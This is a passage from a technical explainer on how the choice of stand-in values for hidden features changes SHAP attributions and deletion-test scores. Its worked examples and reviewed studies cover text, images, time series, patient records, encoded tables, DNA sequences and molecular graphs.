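| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

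With the same weights as in the COVID-19 example, "I" gets 0.32, "like" gets 0.62 and "apples" gets 1.17. Now suppose the explainer deletes words, and the model's score for "I apples" falls from 1.3 to 0.7 because the sentence is ungrammatical. If the other scores stay the same, "like" rises to 0.82, "I" falls to 0.22 and "apples" falls to 1.07. This one coalition changes all three values, and "like" gains credit for making the sentence grammatical.

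The words that an explainer never hides also affect its results. Qin and colleagues hid only words from the question and its options, and left the prompt's formatting in place. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the formatting, the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" on one model's output fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

### Six ways to hide a photograph from a model that can read

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. If a stand-in removes the picture, the model should answer as it does when it receives only the question, which is a check that image classifiers don't allow. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, using Qwen3-VL-4B and 100 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. They hid the whole picture in six ways and measured how far the answer probabilities were from those for the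 question alone.

They also used Shapley values to calculate a score that is higher when an answer depends more on the text than on the picture. The table shows the average score for questions the model answered correctly and for those it answered incorrectly.

| Stand-in | Divergence from text-only answer | Score, correct answers | Score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | −0.41 | +0.18 |
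| Mean token | 1.38 | −0.66 | −0.15 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | −0.47 | +0.03 |
| Black picture | 2.72 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Blurred picture | 3.14 | −0.42 | +0.14 |
| Grey picture | 3.27 | −0.52 | −0.03 |

Attention masking came closest to the text-only answer by a wide margin. That answer is a reasonable standard, but it suits attention masking particularly well because in both cases the model receives no picture content. With a black picture, the model still receives an image and can sensibly answer "no" when asked whether it shows a dog. The check also covers only the case where the whole picture is hidden, while most coalitions hide part of it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues left out generated infill because its behaviour depends on the generator.

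The choice of stand-in hardly affected how the answers ranked. The rank correlation with attention masking was at least 0.947 for all five alternatives. But the choice did shift the scores themselves, and the average for wrong answers was positive with three stand-ins and negative with the other three. Any of the six would work for finding the answers that rely most on text, but someone who treats zero as the boundary between relying on text and relying on the picture could reach opposite conclusions depending on the stand-in.

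### Hiding a field in a table written as text

Some developers fine-tune language models on tables, with each row written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". An explainer could treat every token as a feature, but a number may consist of several tokens. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, point out that hiding the "5" in "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0". The input then describes a newborn instead of a person of unknown age, so the change in the model's output has little to do with how much age matters.

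TabSHAP therefore omits the whole "key:value" field and leaves the instructions around it unchanged. This keeps the remaining text valid, but it is still deletion. If every training row contained an age, a row without one falls outside the training data. If some rows lacked an age, the omission may be informative, like the blanks in the hospital example.

TabSHAP's scores must also be read differently from ordinary SHAP bars. For each field, the method compares how closely the model's class probabilities match those for the full row in coalitions with the field and in coalitions without it. It samples at most 800 coalitions and takes plain averages instead of using the Shapley weights. Chaudhary and colleagues then subtract the lowest score from every score and rescale the results to add up to one. The lowest-ranked field therefore always gets zero, even if the model uses it. The scores also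 don't show whether a field raised or lowered the prediction.

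## Removing parts of a time series

Each reading in a time series is usually close to the ones before and after it, which makes a missing reading hard to model. Replacing it with zero or the series mean puts a jump into a smooth signal, while replacing it with a value that fits its neighbours restores most of the removed information.

### One withheld temperature reading

A sensor in a building records 14, 16, 17 and 18 °C at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. The average reading in the training data is 12 °C. A model predicts how much power the cooling system will need, adding 1 kW for every degree at 11:00 and ignoring the other readings. The table shows what the 11:00 reading adds to the prediction when all the other readings are known.

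| Stand-in for the 11:00 reading | Value | Contribution of the real reading | What a positive bar would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 °C | +17 kW | It was above freezing |
| Training mean | 12 °C | +5 kW | It was warmer than average |
| Last value | 16 °C | +1 kW | It was warmer than an hour earlier |
| Forecast from the earlier readings | 18 °C | −1 kW | It warmed up faster than expected |
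| Interpolation | 17 °C | 0 kW | It was above the line between its neighbours |

The forecast continues the earlier rise of 2 degrees an hour. The full conditional rule would also use the 12:00 reading, so its estimate would probably be closer to the interpolated value. As with tabular data, the result of replacing a value with zero depends on the unit.

Suppose another model raises a fault alarm when two consecutive readings differ by more than 5 degrees. The real readings never differ by more than 2. Replacing the 11:00 reading with 0 or 12 °C makes the signal jump and sets off the alarm. The chart then shows the 11:00 reading as preventing a fault that only the replacement value created. Copying values from real recordings doesn't solve this. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for industrial sensors, follows the marginal rule and fills absent parts from background recordings, so a reading of 2 °C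 from a cold day would set off the same alarm.

Many explainers treat a stretch of consecutive points as one feature, which saves computation but leaves gaps too wide for interpolation to restore when a feature is removed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series. The number of segments mattered more than where the boundaries fell, and segments of equal length usually did best. Replacing removed segments with zeros or with the average training series usually led to similar scores.

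### Filling gaps with the model's own forecasts

The inputs of a forecasting model are often earlier values of the same series, called lags. In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) replace an absent lag with the model's one-step-ahead forecast of it. They then use the Shapley formula to measure how much each lag reduces the forecast error over a whole test set.

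The first test of this method used 1,000 simulated values. Each value depended on lag 1 with a coefficient of 0.4 and on lag 3 with a coefficient of −0.5, but not directly on lag 2. Lags 1 and 3 had the highest importance values for both a classical statistical model and a neural network. Some other lags had small nonzero importance values.

Small values of this kind are to be expected, because a forecast can give credit to a lag that the model doesn't use. If lag 1 is absent and the stand-in is a forecast from the values before it, the model's output becomes

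$$0.4\,(0.4\,y_{t-2} - 0.5\,y_{t-4}) - 0.5\,y_{t-3} = 0.16\,y_{t-2} - 0.5\,y_{t-3} - 0.2\,y_{t-4}$$

Lag 2 now has a coefficient of 0.16, although its coefficient in the model is zero. The conditional rule can also give nonzero attributions to features the model doesn't use.

In a nonlinear simulation, the method found the three lags that generated the data (1, 12 and 13). On monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, it highlighted the same three lags, as expected from a yearly cycle, and also lag 9 for the neural network. Cardenas and colleagues also tried filling gaps with a linear regression on the other lags. This gave similar results to using the model's own forecasts in simple linear cases, but the forecasts gave clearer results in nonlinear cases. The paper compares plots with the expected lags but gives no measure of error.

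Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that if the model forecasts badly, the stand-ins are bad too and the importances can be misleading. They therefore tested only carefully tuned models. Someone trying to find out why a model performs poorly would have less reason to trust the importances.

### Redrawing part of a heartbeat

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains models that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs). Its features are the parts of a heartbeat that cardiologists recognise, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the ventricles contract. GRAIL describes each part by a few properties, such as its height and width. To remove a part, it samples new values for these properties and generates a smooth curve that has those values and joins the rest of the signal.

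By default, the new values come from normal heartbeats, so a bar shows how the patient's heartbeat differs from a normal one. GRAIL draws these values without taking the patient's other waves into account, so a new QRS complex can look plausible and join smoothly but not belong with those waves. GRAIL is closer to a marginal rule with smooth joins than to the conditional rule, even though its generator is conditional.

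Menadjiev and colleagues also tried sampling absent properties conditional on the known ones, but this left the attributions of whole parts unchanged. They conditioned only on other properties of the same part, and when a part is absent, so are all its properties, which leaves nothing to condition on.

They also tested the generator directly, by checking how often real values fell within its predicted ranges. The mismatch was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 means perfect agreement. The generator was miscalibrated on the same data sets where GRAIL's explanations scored best.

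### Patient histories

Dynamic survival models predict how long a patient will remain free of an event, such as death or the onset of a disease, from measurements taken over many visits. Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026), in *DynSHAP*, divide the patient's history into periods and treat each measurement in each period as a feature. Their marginal version fills absent entries from other patients. Their temporal version predicts each absent value from the period before:

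$$x_t = w \cdot x_{t-1} + b + \text{random noise}$$

The temporal version is only partly conditional because it uses earlier values but not later ones. If the patient's blood value is known for period 6 but not for period 5, the stand-in for period 5 does not depend on the later value and may not fit it.

Anokhina and colleagues tested both versions on 2,000 simulated patients with two neural networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. They defined the true attributions by the conditional rule, a choice that should favour the temporal version. The table shows the root mean squared error.

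| Estimator | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

The temporal version halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did slightly worse than random noise. It beat noise on mean absolute error but was still much worse than the marginal version. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relations in the data. A linear prediction from the previous period is a crude model of a patient's history, and the results give little reason to prefer it in general.

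The choice also affects the explanation a doctor would see. On records of 312 patients with liver disease, the marginal version gave nearly all the credit for Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions to the last period, while the temporal version gave more to earlier ones. Anokhina and colleagues worry that marginal methods overrate recent data, but this network may depend mostly on the latest measurement because it receives that measurement directly as well as through a summary of the history. Even if the network did not use earlier visits, the temporal version would give them some credit because they help predict the latest one.

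### Forecasting models that can run without some inputs

Some recent forecasting models accept histories of any length and any number of additional inputs. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this flexibility to calculate SHAP values without background data. It explains two such models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which forecast the next day's electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

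Hertel and colleagues use seven features: four periods of past demand, plus holidays, temperature and sunlight. They withhold the oldest period by shortening the history. For more recent periods, they mark the values as missing in Chronos-2 and delete the rows in TabPFN-TS. They leave out absent weather or holiday data. Seven features give only 128 coalitions, so they can run all of them, which takes about 5 seconds per forecast with Chronos-2 and 6 minutes with TabPFN-TS.

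Past demand received 89% of the total absolute attribution in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS. In Chronos-2, the last day of demand received 22%, almost as much as all demand from more than four weeks earlier. The other inputs affected the forecasts as energy experts would expect. For example, colder weather raised the forecast on cold days.

The approach avoids invented readings, but it depends on the models forecasting sensibly from partial inputs. There is good evidence that Chronos-2 does this for the coalition without weather and holiday data. Its average error was 214 megawatts, compared with 156 when it had those data, which is about as good as a transformer trained on one year of local data (213). But other coalitions contain only a single day of past demand, and TabPFN-TS needed at least two weeks to beat a simple rule that repeats the last day of the same type. Poor forecasts from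 very short histories therefore also affect the attributions.

When no features are known, Hertel and colleagues use average demand over roughly the past year as the base value instead of running the model. The first feature to join a coalition therefore also gets credit for the switch from this fixed number to the model's forecast.

A developer can instead prepare a model for gaps during training. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sets random time steps and features to zero while training a transformer, which also learns to output Shapley values directly. The transformer's explanations scored about as well as those of TimeSHAP, an earlier method, in less than a third of the time. But if zero is also a possible reading, the model may confuse a real zero with a withheld value.

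### Deletion tests have an absence rule too

Real data rarely come with true attributions, so most of these studies use deletion tests, which remove the features with the highest attributions first and measure how much the prediction changes. A large early change counts as a sign of a good explanation. But the test also has to replace what it removes, and the choice of replacement can determine which explainer scores best.

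Suppose a model adds an indoor temperature of 20 °C, which averages 19 °C, and an outdoor temperature of 8 °C, which averages 3 °C. An explainer that replaces absent features with zero attributes 20 to the indoor temperature and 8 to the outdoor temperature, so it ranks the indoor temperature first. An explainer that replaces them with their averages attributes 1 and 5, so it ranks the outdoor temperature first. The table shows how far the output falls when a test deletes each explainer's top feature.

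| Stand-in used by the test | Top feature of the zero explainer | Top feature of the mean explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |

Each test favours the explainer that replaces removed parts of the series in the same way the test does. Both explainers are right about the model, and the result depends only on which comparison the test's designer chose.

GRAIL's evaluation shows the same effect at full scale. Menadjiev and colleagues scored each method twice, once by redrawing the removed parts with GRAIL's generator and once with a replacement that isn't meant to look realistic. The score is the correlation between the attributions and the model's response to each removal. The table includes two competing methods: WindowSHAP, which attributes predictions to windows of time, and GroupSegment-SHAP, which attributes them to groups of related variables over an interval.

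| Method | Synthetic data, redrawn | Synthetic data, unrealistic | ECGs, redrawn | ECGs, unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| WindowSHAP | −0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | −0.36 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

On the synthetic data, GRAIL falls from first place to last when the replacement is unrealistic. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching-to-the-test", so they report both scores. They also write that GRAIL still wins on real data with the kind of replacement its rivals use, but on the ECGs, eight of the twelve rivals scored higher than it did in that test.

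*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) replaced hidden values with each variable's mean, both in the explainer and in the test. The method it introduced scored highest on all four data sets. The rival methods used the same mean, so that choice doesn't explain why they scored lower. But the main comparison used only this kind of deletion, and the result may not hold for others.

Kim and Park tested other stand-ins on one data set, where replacing the mean with zero or noise lowered the score by 4% and 5%, respectively. They also changed the background data ten times for one sample from each data set, and the attributions stayed similar. This is a weak test because the method uses only the averages of the background data, which barely change between large random samples.

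Papadeas and colleagues found that the choice of stand-in mattered for a neural network that classified stars by their brightness over time. Whether zero or the average series gave better explanations depended on which replacement values the scoring test used. In the DynSHAP study, the deletion test replaced removed entries with background data, which Anokhina and colleagues say favours marginal methods. On the simulated patients with DySurv, the test gave both versions the same score, 0.0213, even though the temporal version had half the error against the known attributions.

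A stand-in can also resemble one of the classes. If a flat line at zero looks like a healthy machine, replacing the most important parts of a healthy recording with zeros leaves the prediction at "healthy", even if the explanation is right. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that an explanation method's score can differ between classes in this way across several data sets, models and stand-ins. The stand-ins that worked best overall often had the largest differences. They propose lowering a method's average score by half the gap between two classes. A method that scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other then gets 0 instead of 0.5.

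### How TempShap's advantage reversed

The clearest example of this dependence comes from October 2026. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, explain the errors of forecasting models. Each feature is one variable at one time step, which they call a cell, and absent cells take the variable's training mean. The value function is the negative squared error of the forecast:

$$v(S) = -(Y - \hat Y_S)^2$$

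Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ_S is the forecast when only the cells in S are known. A cell with a positive attribution reduces the error, and one with a negative attribution increases it.

Zhao and colleagues used three data sets, on weather, an electricity transformer and exchange rates. They trained three types of model on each and repeated the training three times, for 27 runs in all. In every run, they deleted cells in order of importance, 10% at a time, and calculated the score

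$$\sum_j 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j)$$

U measures the model's performance after each step, with 1 for the full input and 0 when every cell is masked. The score is high if performance falls early. The cell rankings were computed on 24 stretches of data and scored on 24 others.

The main comparison method was PAX-TS, which changes small parts of the input and measures how the forecast responds. Another was leave-one-out, which replaces one cell at a time with its mean. The first test replaced deleted cells with their training means. The second replaced them with their expected values given the remaining cells, calculated from a joint normal distribution fitted to the training data. The rankings were the same in both tests.

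| Result | Deletion with means | Deletion with conditional means |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which TempShap beat PAX-TS | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Runs in which TempShap beat leave-one-out | 26 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| Median score of TempShap | 0.931 | 0.097 |
| Median score of PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 |
| Median score of leave-one-out | 0.892 | 0.216 |
| Median score of TempShap, ignoring signs | 0.901 | 0.269 |

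A badly fitting normal distribution could have caused the reversal, so Zhao and colleagues checked how well it predicted deleted cells in one of the three training repeats. It did worse than the training mean in 22 of 72 checks on the transformer data, but never on the weather or exchange-rate data. Leaving out all nine transformer runs did not restore TempShap's advantage. It beat leave-one-out in only 5 of the remaining 18 runs, and PAX-TS in at most 3, since it beat PAX-TS only three times in total.

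The poor fit on one data set therefore doesn't explain the reversal. But a normal distribution can do better than the training mean and still miss much of how the cells depend on one another. The second test also inserts a single expected value instead of averaging the model's output over many plausible values, so for nonlinear models it only approximates the conditional rule.

The reversal shows that TempShap's advantage depends on how the test deletes cells. It doesn't show that PAX-TS explains the models better, because the experiment doesn't establish which kind of deletion is right. TempShap's rankings came from mean masking in both tests, so the experiment also doesn't show how TempShap would perform if it used conditional means.

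TempShap's treatment of duplicated information probably also helped it. Using the same replacement value as the test doesn't fully explain its results, because leave-one-out also uses the training mean and did worse than TempShap in 26 of 27 runs where the test used it too. In a simulation with two nearly identical variables, leave-one-out gave the pair only about half of their joint value, because each could replace the other, while TempShap gave them about all of it.

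The signs of the attributions matter as well. TempShap's ranking deletes the helpful cells first and the harmful ones last. Once the helpful cells have been replaced with means, the remaining harmful cells can make the forecast worse than masking every cell would, which raises TempShap's score. Ranking cells by absolute attribution removed most of TempShap's advantage over PAX-TS in the first test but gave the best median score in the second. Zhao and colleagues call the dependence on the type of deletion an open problem.

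Switching the stand-in from means to conditional draws moved the average position of the time steps that seemed important by about one step or less in eight of nine cases, and by three in the ninth, out of 24 steps. These small shifts are weak evidence that the same steps stayed important, because most of the importance profiles were nearly flat, and the average position of a flat profile is close to the middle under any rule.

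## Linked columns, DNA sequences and graphs

Some off-data inputs are impossible, not just unusual. A person has one housing status on a form, the shares of a budget add up to 100%, and each position in a DNA sequence holds exactly one letter. An explainer that replaces one part of an input and keeps the rest can break such a rule. The model still returns an output for the impossible input, and the Shapley formula includes that output.

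The usual fix is to treat the linked parts as one feature, so they are always known or absent together. The marginal rule copies absent values from one background row at a time, so all the parts of a group then come from the same real case.

### A category spread over several columns

Most models need numbers, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several 0/1 columns, one for each possible value. If the possible values for housing are "own", "rent" and "live with family", a homeowner has a 1 in the "own" column and 0 in the other two.

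If the explainer fixes only "own" at 1 and takes the other columns from a renter's row, the resulting person both owns and rents. If it fixes only "rent" at 0, the renter's row supplies 0 for the other two columns, and the person has no housing status. With one background row for each status, the six partial coalitions of these columns produce 18 inputs, 8 of which have two statuses or none.

These inputs can change the SHAP values. A credit model gives 100 points to applicants who have a job, own their home and do not rent, and 0 to everyone else. The check on renting is redundant for real applicants. The applicant being explained owns a home and has a job, while the reference applicant rents and has no job. Only the full coalition, which takes all three values from the applicant being explained, passes all three checks, so "own", "rent" and "job" get 33.3 points each.

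| How the explainer treats housing | Own | Rent | Housing in total | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns, model checks "own" and "rent" | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Separate columns, model checks only "own" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| One feature, either model | – | – | 50 | 50 |

The two models give the same prediction for every possible applicant, but adding up the credit for the housing columns gives housing twice as much credit as the job in one model and equal credit in the other. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* calls adding up columns this way "a common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. In the first model, this gives 25 points each to "own" and "rent" and 50 to the job. The housing total no longer depends on predictions for impossible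 applicants, but the split between "own" and "rent" still does.

Even under the conditional rule, adding up the attributions of the encoded columns can give the wrong total, because the extra columns change the weights, as the copy of column B did in the earlier example. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that treating the encoded columns as one feature recovers the attribution of the original category. In their simulation, the sum often had the opposite sign to that attribution, and the attributions of the numerical features changed too.

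The simplest approach is often to run SHAP on the table before encoding, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* does. The explainer then replaces "own" with "rent" in a single column, and the encoding step always sets exactly one of the resulting columns to 1. This requires an explainer that treats the encoding and the model as one function, such as Kernel SHAP, so the user loses the speed of TreeSHAP.

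A single housing bar combines the credit for owning with the credit for not renting. Someone who needs more detail can make one chart with renters as the background data and another with people who live with family.

### Shares that add up to 100%

A household spends 50% of its income on housing and 30% on food, and saves 20%. The reference household has shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. If only the housing share is replaced with the reference value, the shares add up to 80%. If only the savings share is replaced, they add up to 120%.

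Two models score households by their savings. One reads the savings column, and the other subtracts housing and food from 100. They give the same score for every real budget, and both score the household 20 points below the reference.

| How the model finds the savings share | Housing | Food | Savings | Budget as one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the savings column | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
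| Subtracts housing and food from 100 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

One chart attributes the lower score to low savings, and the other attributes it to high housing costs. Treating the budget as one feature makes the charts agree, but the remaining bar shows the household only that its budget lowers the score.

To keep more detail, the analyst has to decide how the other shares adjust when one changes. Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, define effects through explicit changes to the whole composition. In one example, they set a share to zero and scale up the others in proportion. For this household, removing housing that way raises food to 60% and savings to 40%, so both models add 20 points. If all the housing money went into savings instead, the savings share would be 70% and both models would add 50 points. Both figures measure the effect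 of a clearly defined change, and both use possible budgets.

Lundborg and Pfister measure average effects on an outcome, not Shapley values. An explainer could borrow their rescaling, but it would credit housing in the first model, which does not use that column. The conditional rule creates the same conflict.

### A ratio stored beside its parts

Credit data often contain debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant owes $20,000 and earns $50,000, a ratio of 40%. The reference applicant owes $10,000 and earns $100,000, a ratio of 10%. If the explainer replaces only the applicant's income with the reference value, the row still has a ratio of 40%, although $20,000 of debt on an income of $100,000 is 20%.

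Suppose the model subtracts one point for each percentage point of the ratio and ignores the other two columns.

| Method | Debt | Income | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate features | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| One feature | – | – | – | −30 |
| Debt and income, with the ratio recalculated | −15 | −15 | – | −30 |

The first row is correct about the columns the model reads, but an applicant could think it means that earning more would not help. The grouped bar avoids that mistake but does not show the separate effects of debt and income. The last method is usually the most useful for the applicant. It replaces only debt and income, then calculates the ratio from them before each call to the model. Changing either one from its reference value moves the ratio from 10% to 20%, and changing both moves it to 40%, so they share the 30 points equally. This method does not show whether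 the model uses the ratio or its parts, which a developer may need to know.

*RelShap* automates repairs of this kind by looking for columns that determine others. In its loan example, age determines a "life stage" column. Kernel SHAP combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older" and made life stage the main reason for a rejection, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap fills in the matching life stage whenever the age is known, which reduced its attribution to zero and made age the main reason.

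A controlled test used a model whose outputs for real rows depended only on age. Kernel SHAP broke the link between age and life stage in 31.8% of its coalitions. Estimating the conditional distribution reduced this to 4.8%, and RelShap reduced it to zero. An estimated conditional rule can still produce impossible rows, which matters if the model reacts strongly to them. But RelShap depends on finding the right links, and in a small table where no two people share an age, age appears to determine every other column.

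Grouping also reduces computation. Treating three of ten columns as one feature cuts the number of coalitions from 1,024 to 256. *shapr* (2025), a package for conditional Shapley values, lets users specify such groups. Grouping always loses the ranking within the group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for strongly correlated features such as income and debt-to-income ratio. It proposes averaging attributions over many models and reporting ties between interchangeable features, which keeps the ranking between groups stable but gives up the ranking within them.

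### DNA letters and the meaning of zero

Models that take DNA sequences as input use the same 0/1 coding. Each position has four columns, for the letters A, C, G and T, and exactly one of them is 1. Setting all four to zero describes a position with no letter, like a person with no housing status. An all-zero position means "unknown letter" only if the model was trained with that coding.

Suppose a model adds 5 points at some position whichever letter is there. An all-zero reference encodes no letter and adds nothing, so the actual letter gets +5, even though any other letter would have added the same amount. Explainers therefore usually treat the position as one feature and replace it with a value that represents a letter.

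Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set out the two main options. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares a network's output with its output for a reference and passes the difference back through the network to the input. SHAP's DeepExplainer builds on it. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they got sensible results from two kinds of reference:

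- **Background frequencies:** every position holds the usual mix of letters, in their simulation 0.3 A, 0.2 C, 0.2 G and 0.3 T.
- **Shuffled sequences:** the explainer rearranges the letters of the sequence itself several times and averages the results.

Using average DNA as the background shows how a sequence differs from typical DNA, while using shuffled copies compares it with other sequences made of the same letters. For example, suppose a model adds one point for every G or C, and a sequence of 200 letters contains 140 of them. Average DNA of that length scores 80 points, so the SHAP values add up to +60. Every shuffled copy still scores 140, so with that background they add up to zero. A biologist who wants to know whether composition drives the prediction needs the average-DNA background, while one looking for motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to, usually wants to remove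 the effect of composition by using shuffled copies.

The background mix is also physically impossible, since no molecule has a position that is 30% A. Suppose a detector adds up how well four neighbouring positions match the motif GATA and fires only on a perfect score of 4. The background mix scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the detector never fires. But random 200-letter sequences with the same frequencies contain GATA about once on average. A fractional reference can therefore give a different base value from real letters drawn at those frequencies, just as a column mean can in a table.

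### Which shuffle genomics studies use

Neighbouring letters in DNA are correlated. In mammals, for example, G follows C less often than expected by chance. A plain shuffle destroys such patterns, which may itself change the model's output. Most recent studies therefore use a dinucleotide shuffle, which keeps the exact count of each neighbouring pair. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) traces the method to a 1985 paper by Altschul and Erickson. *UniChrom*, a model of contacts between distant stretches of DNA, uses it so that differences in the output come from broken motifs rather than a change in composition.

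The number of shuffles varies between papers. *ChromBPNet*, which predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, averages results across 20 shuffles of each sequence, as do *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100.

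*A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses 10 references, made by shuffling only the known stretches of DNA. Stretches that contain only N, the symbol for an unknown letter, stay the same in every reference, so they get an attribution of zero, like any feature that equals its reference.

A shuffle doesn't always remove the motif, especially in repetitive DNA. GATAGATAGATA contains three copies of GATA. Ten arrangements have the same neighbouring pairs, and every one contains GATA at least once. They average 1.8 copies, so for a model that counts copies of GATA, the SHAP values add up to 1.2 instead of 3.

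Preserving longer patterns in the shuffles makes this worse, because the chart can then explain less. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* offers shuffles that preserve the frequencies of longer words. If the word length is four, every shuffle has as many copies of GATA as the original, so the motif's total credit is zero.

Some studies use real sequences as background data instead of shuffled ones. *Inferring and Predicting Clade-Level Relative Transmission Fitness in Seasonal Influenza A* (2026) uses 200 sequences as the background when explaining predictions of how fast flu variants spread. This compares a variant with other flu viruses, whereas shuffling a viral gene would compare it with a sequence that could hardly belong to a virus. The approach suits aligned genomes because a position has the same meaning in every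 sequence, like a column in a table.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* that the reference can strongly affect the results and that genomics has no agreed guideline for choosing one. The studies above suggest that researchers who model regulatory DNA have still settled on a common practice.

### Blanking an atom or deleting it

Graph neural networks work on data made of nodes and links, such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. In each layer, every atom receives messages from its neighbours. An explainer can make an atom absent by blanking its features, such as its element, while keeping its bonds, or by deleting both the atom and its bonds.

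In formamide, a small molecule, the nitrogen and oxygen are both bonded to the same carbon. Suppose a model leaves out hydrogens and gives 10 points if a chain of atoms connects a nitrogen to an oxygen, whatever atoms lie between them. If the explainer blanks the carbon, the chain remains and the model still gives 10 points. If it deletes the carbon, the nitrogen and oxygen are no longer connected and the model gives 0.

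| Absence rule | Output without carbon | Nitrogen | Carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the features | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete the atom and its bonds | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Both rows describe the model correctly. The model's output doesn't depend on the middle atom being carbon, but it does depend on something being there to hold the chain together. Blanking shows the effect of an atom's features within a fixed structure, and deletion also includes the effect of its role in that structure.

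Neither method produces a real molecule. An atom with all its features at zero doesn't match any element, and one with average features is a blend of several. Deletion can leave loose fragments and cut off atoms that are still in the coalition. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) isolates absent nodes by cutting their links. A distant node then can't affect the node being explained, so GraphSVX restores one shortest path between the two. In formamide, restoring the path through the carbon would bring back the 10 points.

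Blanking, which sets features to zero but keeps the bonds, has the opposite weakness, because the bonds reveal the shape of what is hidden. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, measured this with pairs of molecules that share a fragment. They hid everything except the shared fragment, so a perfect mask would make the two solubility predictions equal. Where the hidden part had a single attachment point, the predictions differed by an average of 2.81 before masking and 2.08 after blanking.

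Replacing the hidden part with fragments found in similar surroundings in known compounds lowered the difference to 1.68. This method resembles the conditional rule and usually gives a plausible molecule, but it worked for only 88% of the pairs, and for 53% of those with several attachment points. The averages therefore cover somewhat different sets of molecules.

### What the TN-SHAP-G scores measure

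Even a molecule with 14 atoms has 16,384 coalitions. To reduce the work, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) trains a surrogate, a simpler model with the same layout as the molecule, to learn v(S) from a sample of coalitions. It then calculates the attributions from the surrogate.

They tried both ways of removing atoms on 15 molecules with at most 14 atoms each, from a data set on whether compounds cause mutations. The surrogate trained on about 480 coalitions per molecule. For each absence rule, they also ran the original network on every coalition to get the exact attributions under that rule. The table shows the cosine similarity between the surrogate's attributions and the exact ones, where 1 means the two are proportional.

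| Absence rule | Single atoms | Pairs of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the features (average values) | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Delete the atom and its bonds | 0.989 | 0.886 |

The surrogate learned the first rule more accurately, although it was allowed more capacity for the second. Heidari and Rabusseau explain that deleting atoms changes the routes that messages take, so the output varies less smoothly from one coalition to the next.

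Each row compares the surrogate with exact values under that row's own rule, so these scores are not evidence that blanking gives better explanations. In the formamide example, a perfect surrogate would score 1 in both rows, even though the two sets of exact attributions have a cosine similarity of 0.82. The experiment's results don't include that similarity for the 15 molecules.

In another test in the same paper, Heidari and Rabusseau replaced the features of absent atoms with averages, zeros or ones. Setting every feature to one describes an atom that belongs to all categories at once, and it made the network's output vary about 30 times as much across coalitions as averages did. The surrogate still matched the exact single-atom attributions with a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.997 for averages and 0.976 for zeros.

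## How people read the charts, and how to choose and report a rule

A standard SHAP chart doesn't show which absence rule was used, so readers have to guess what comparison each bar represents, and the most natural guess is often wrong.

### Misreadings and the rules behind them

| What the chart shows | Common misreading | Rules that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
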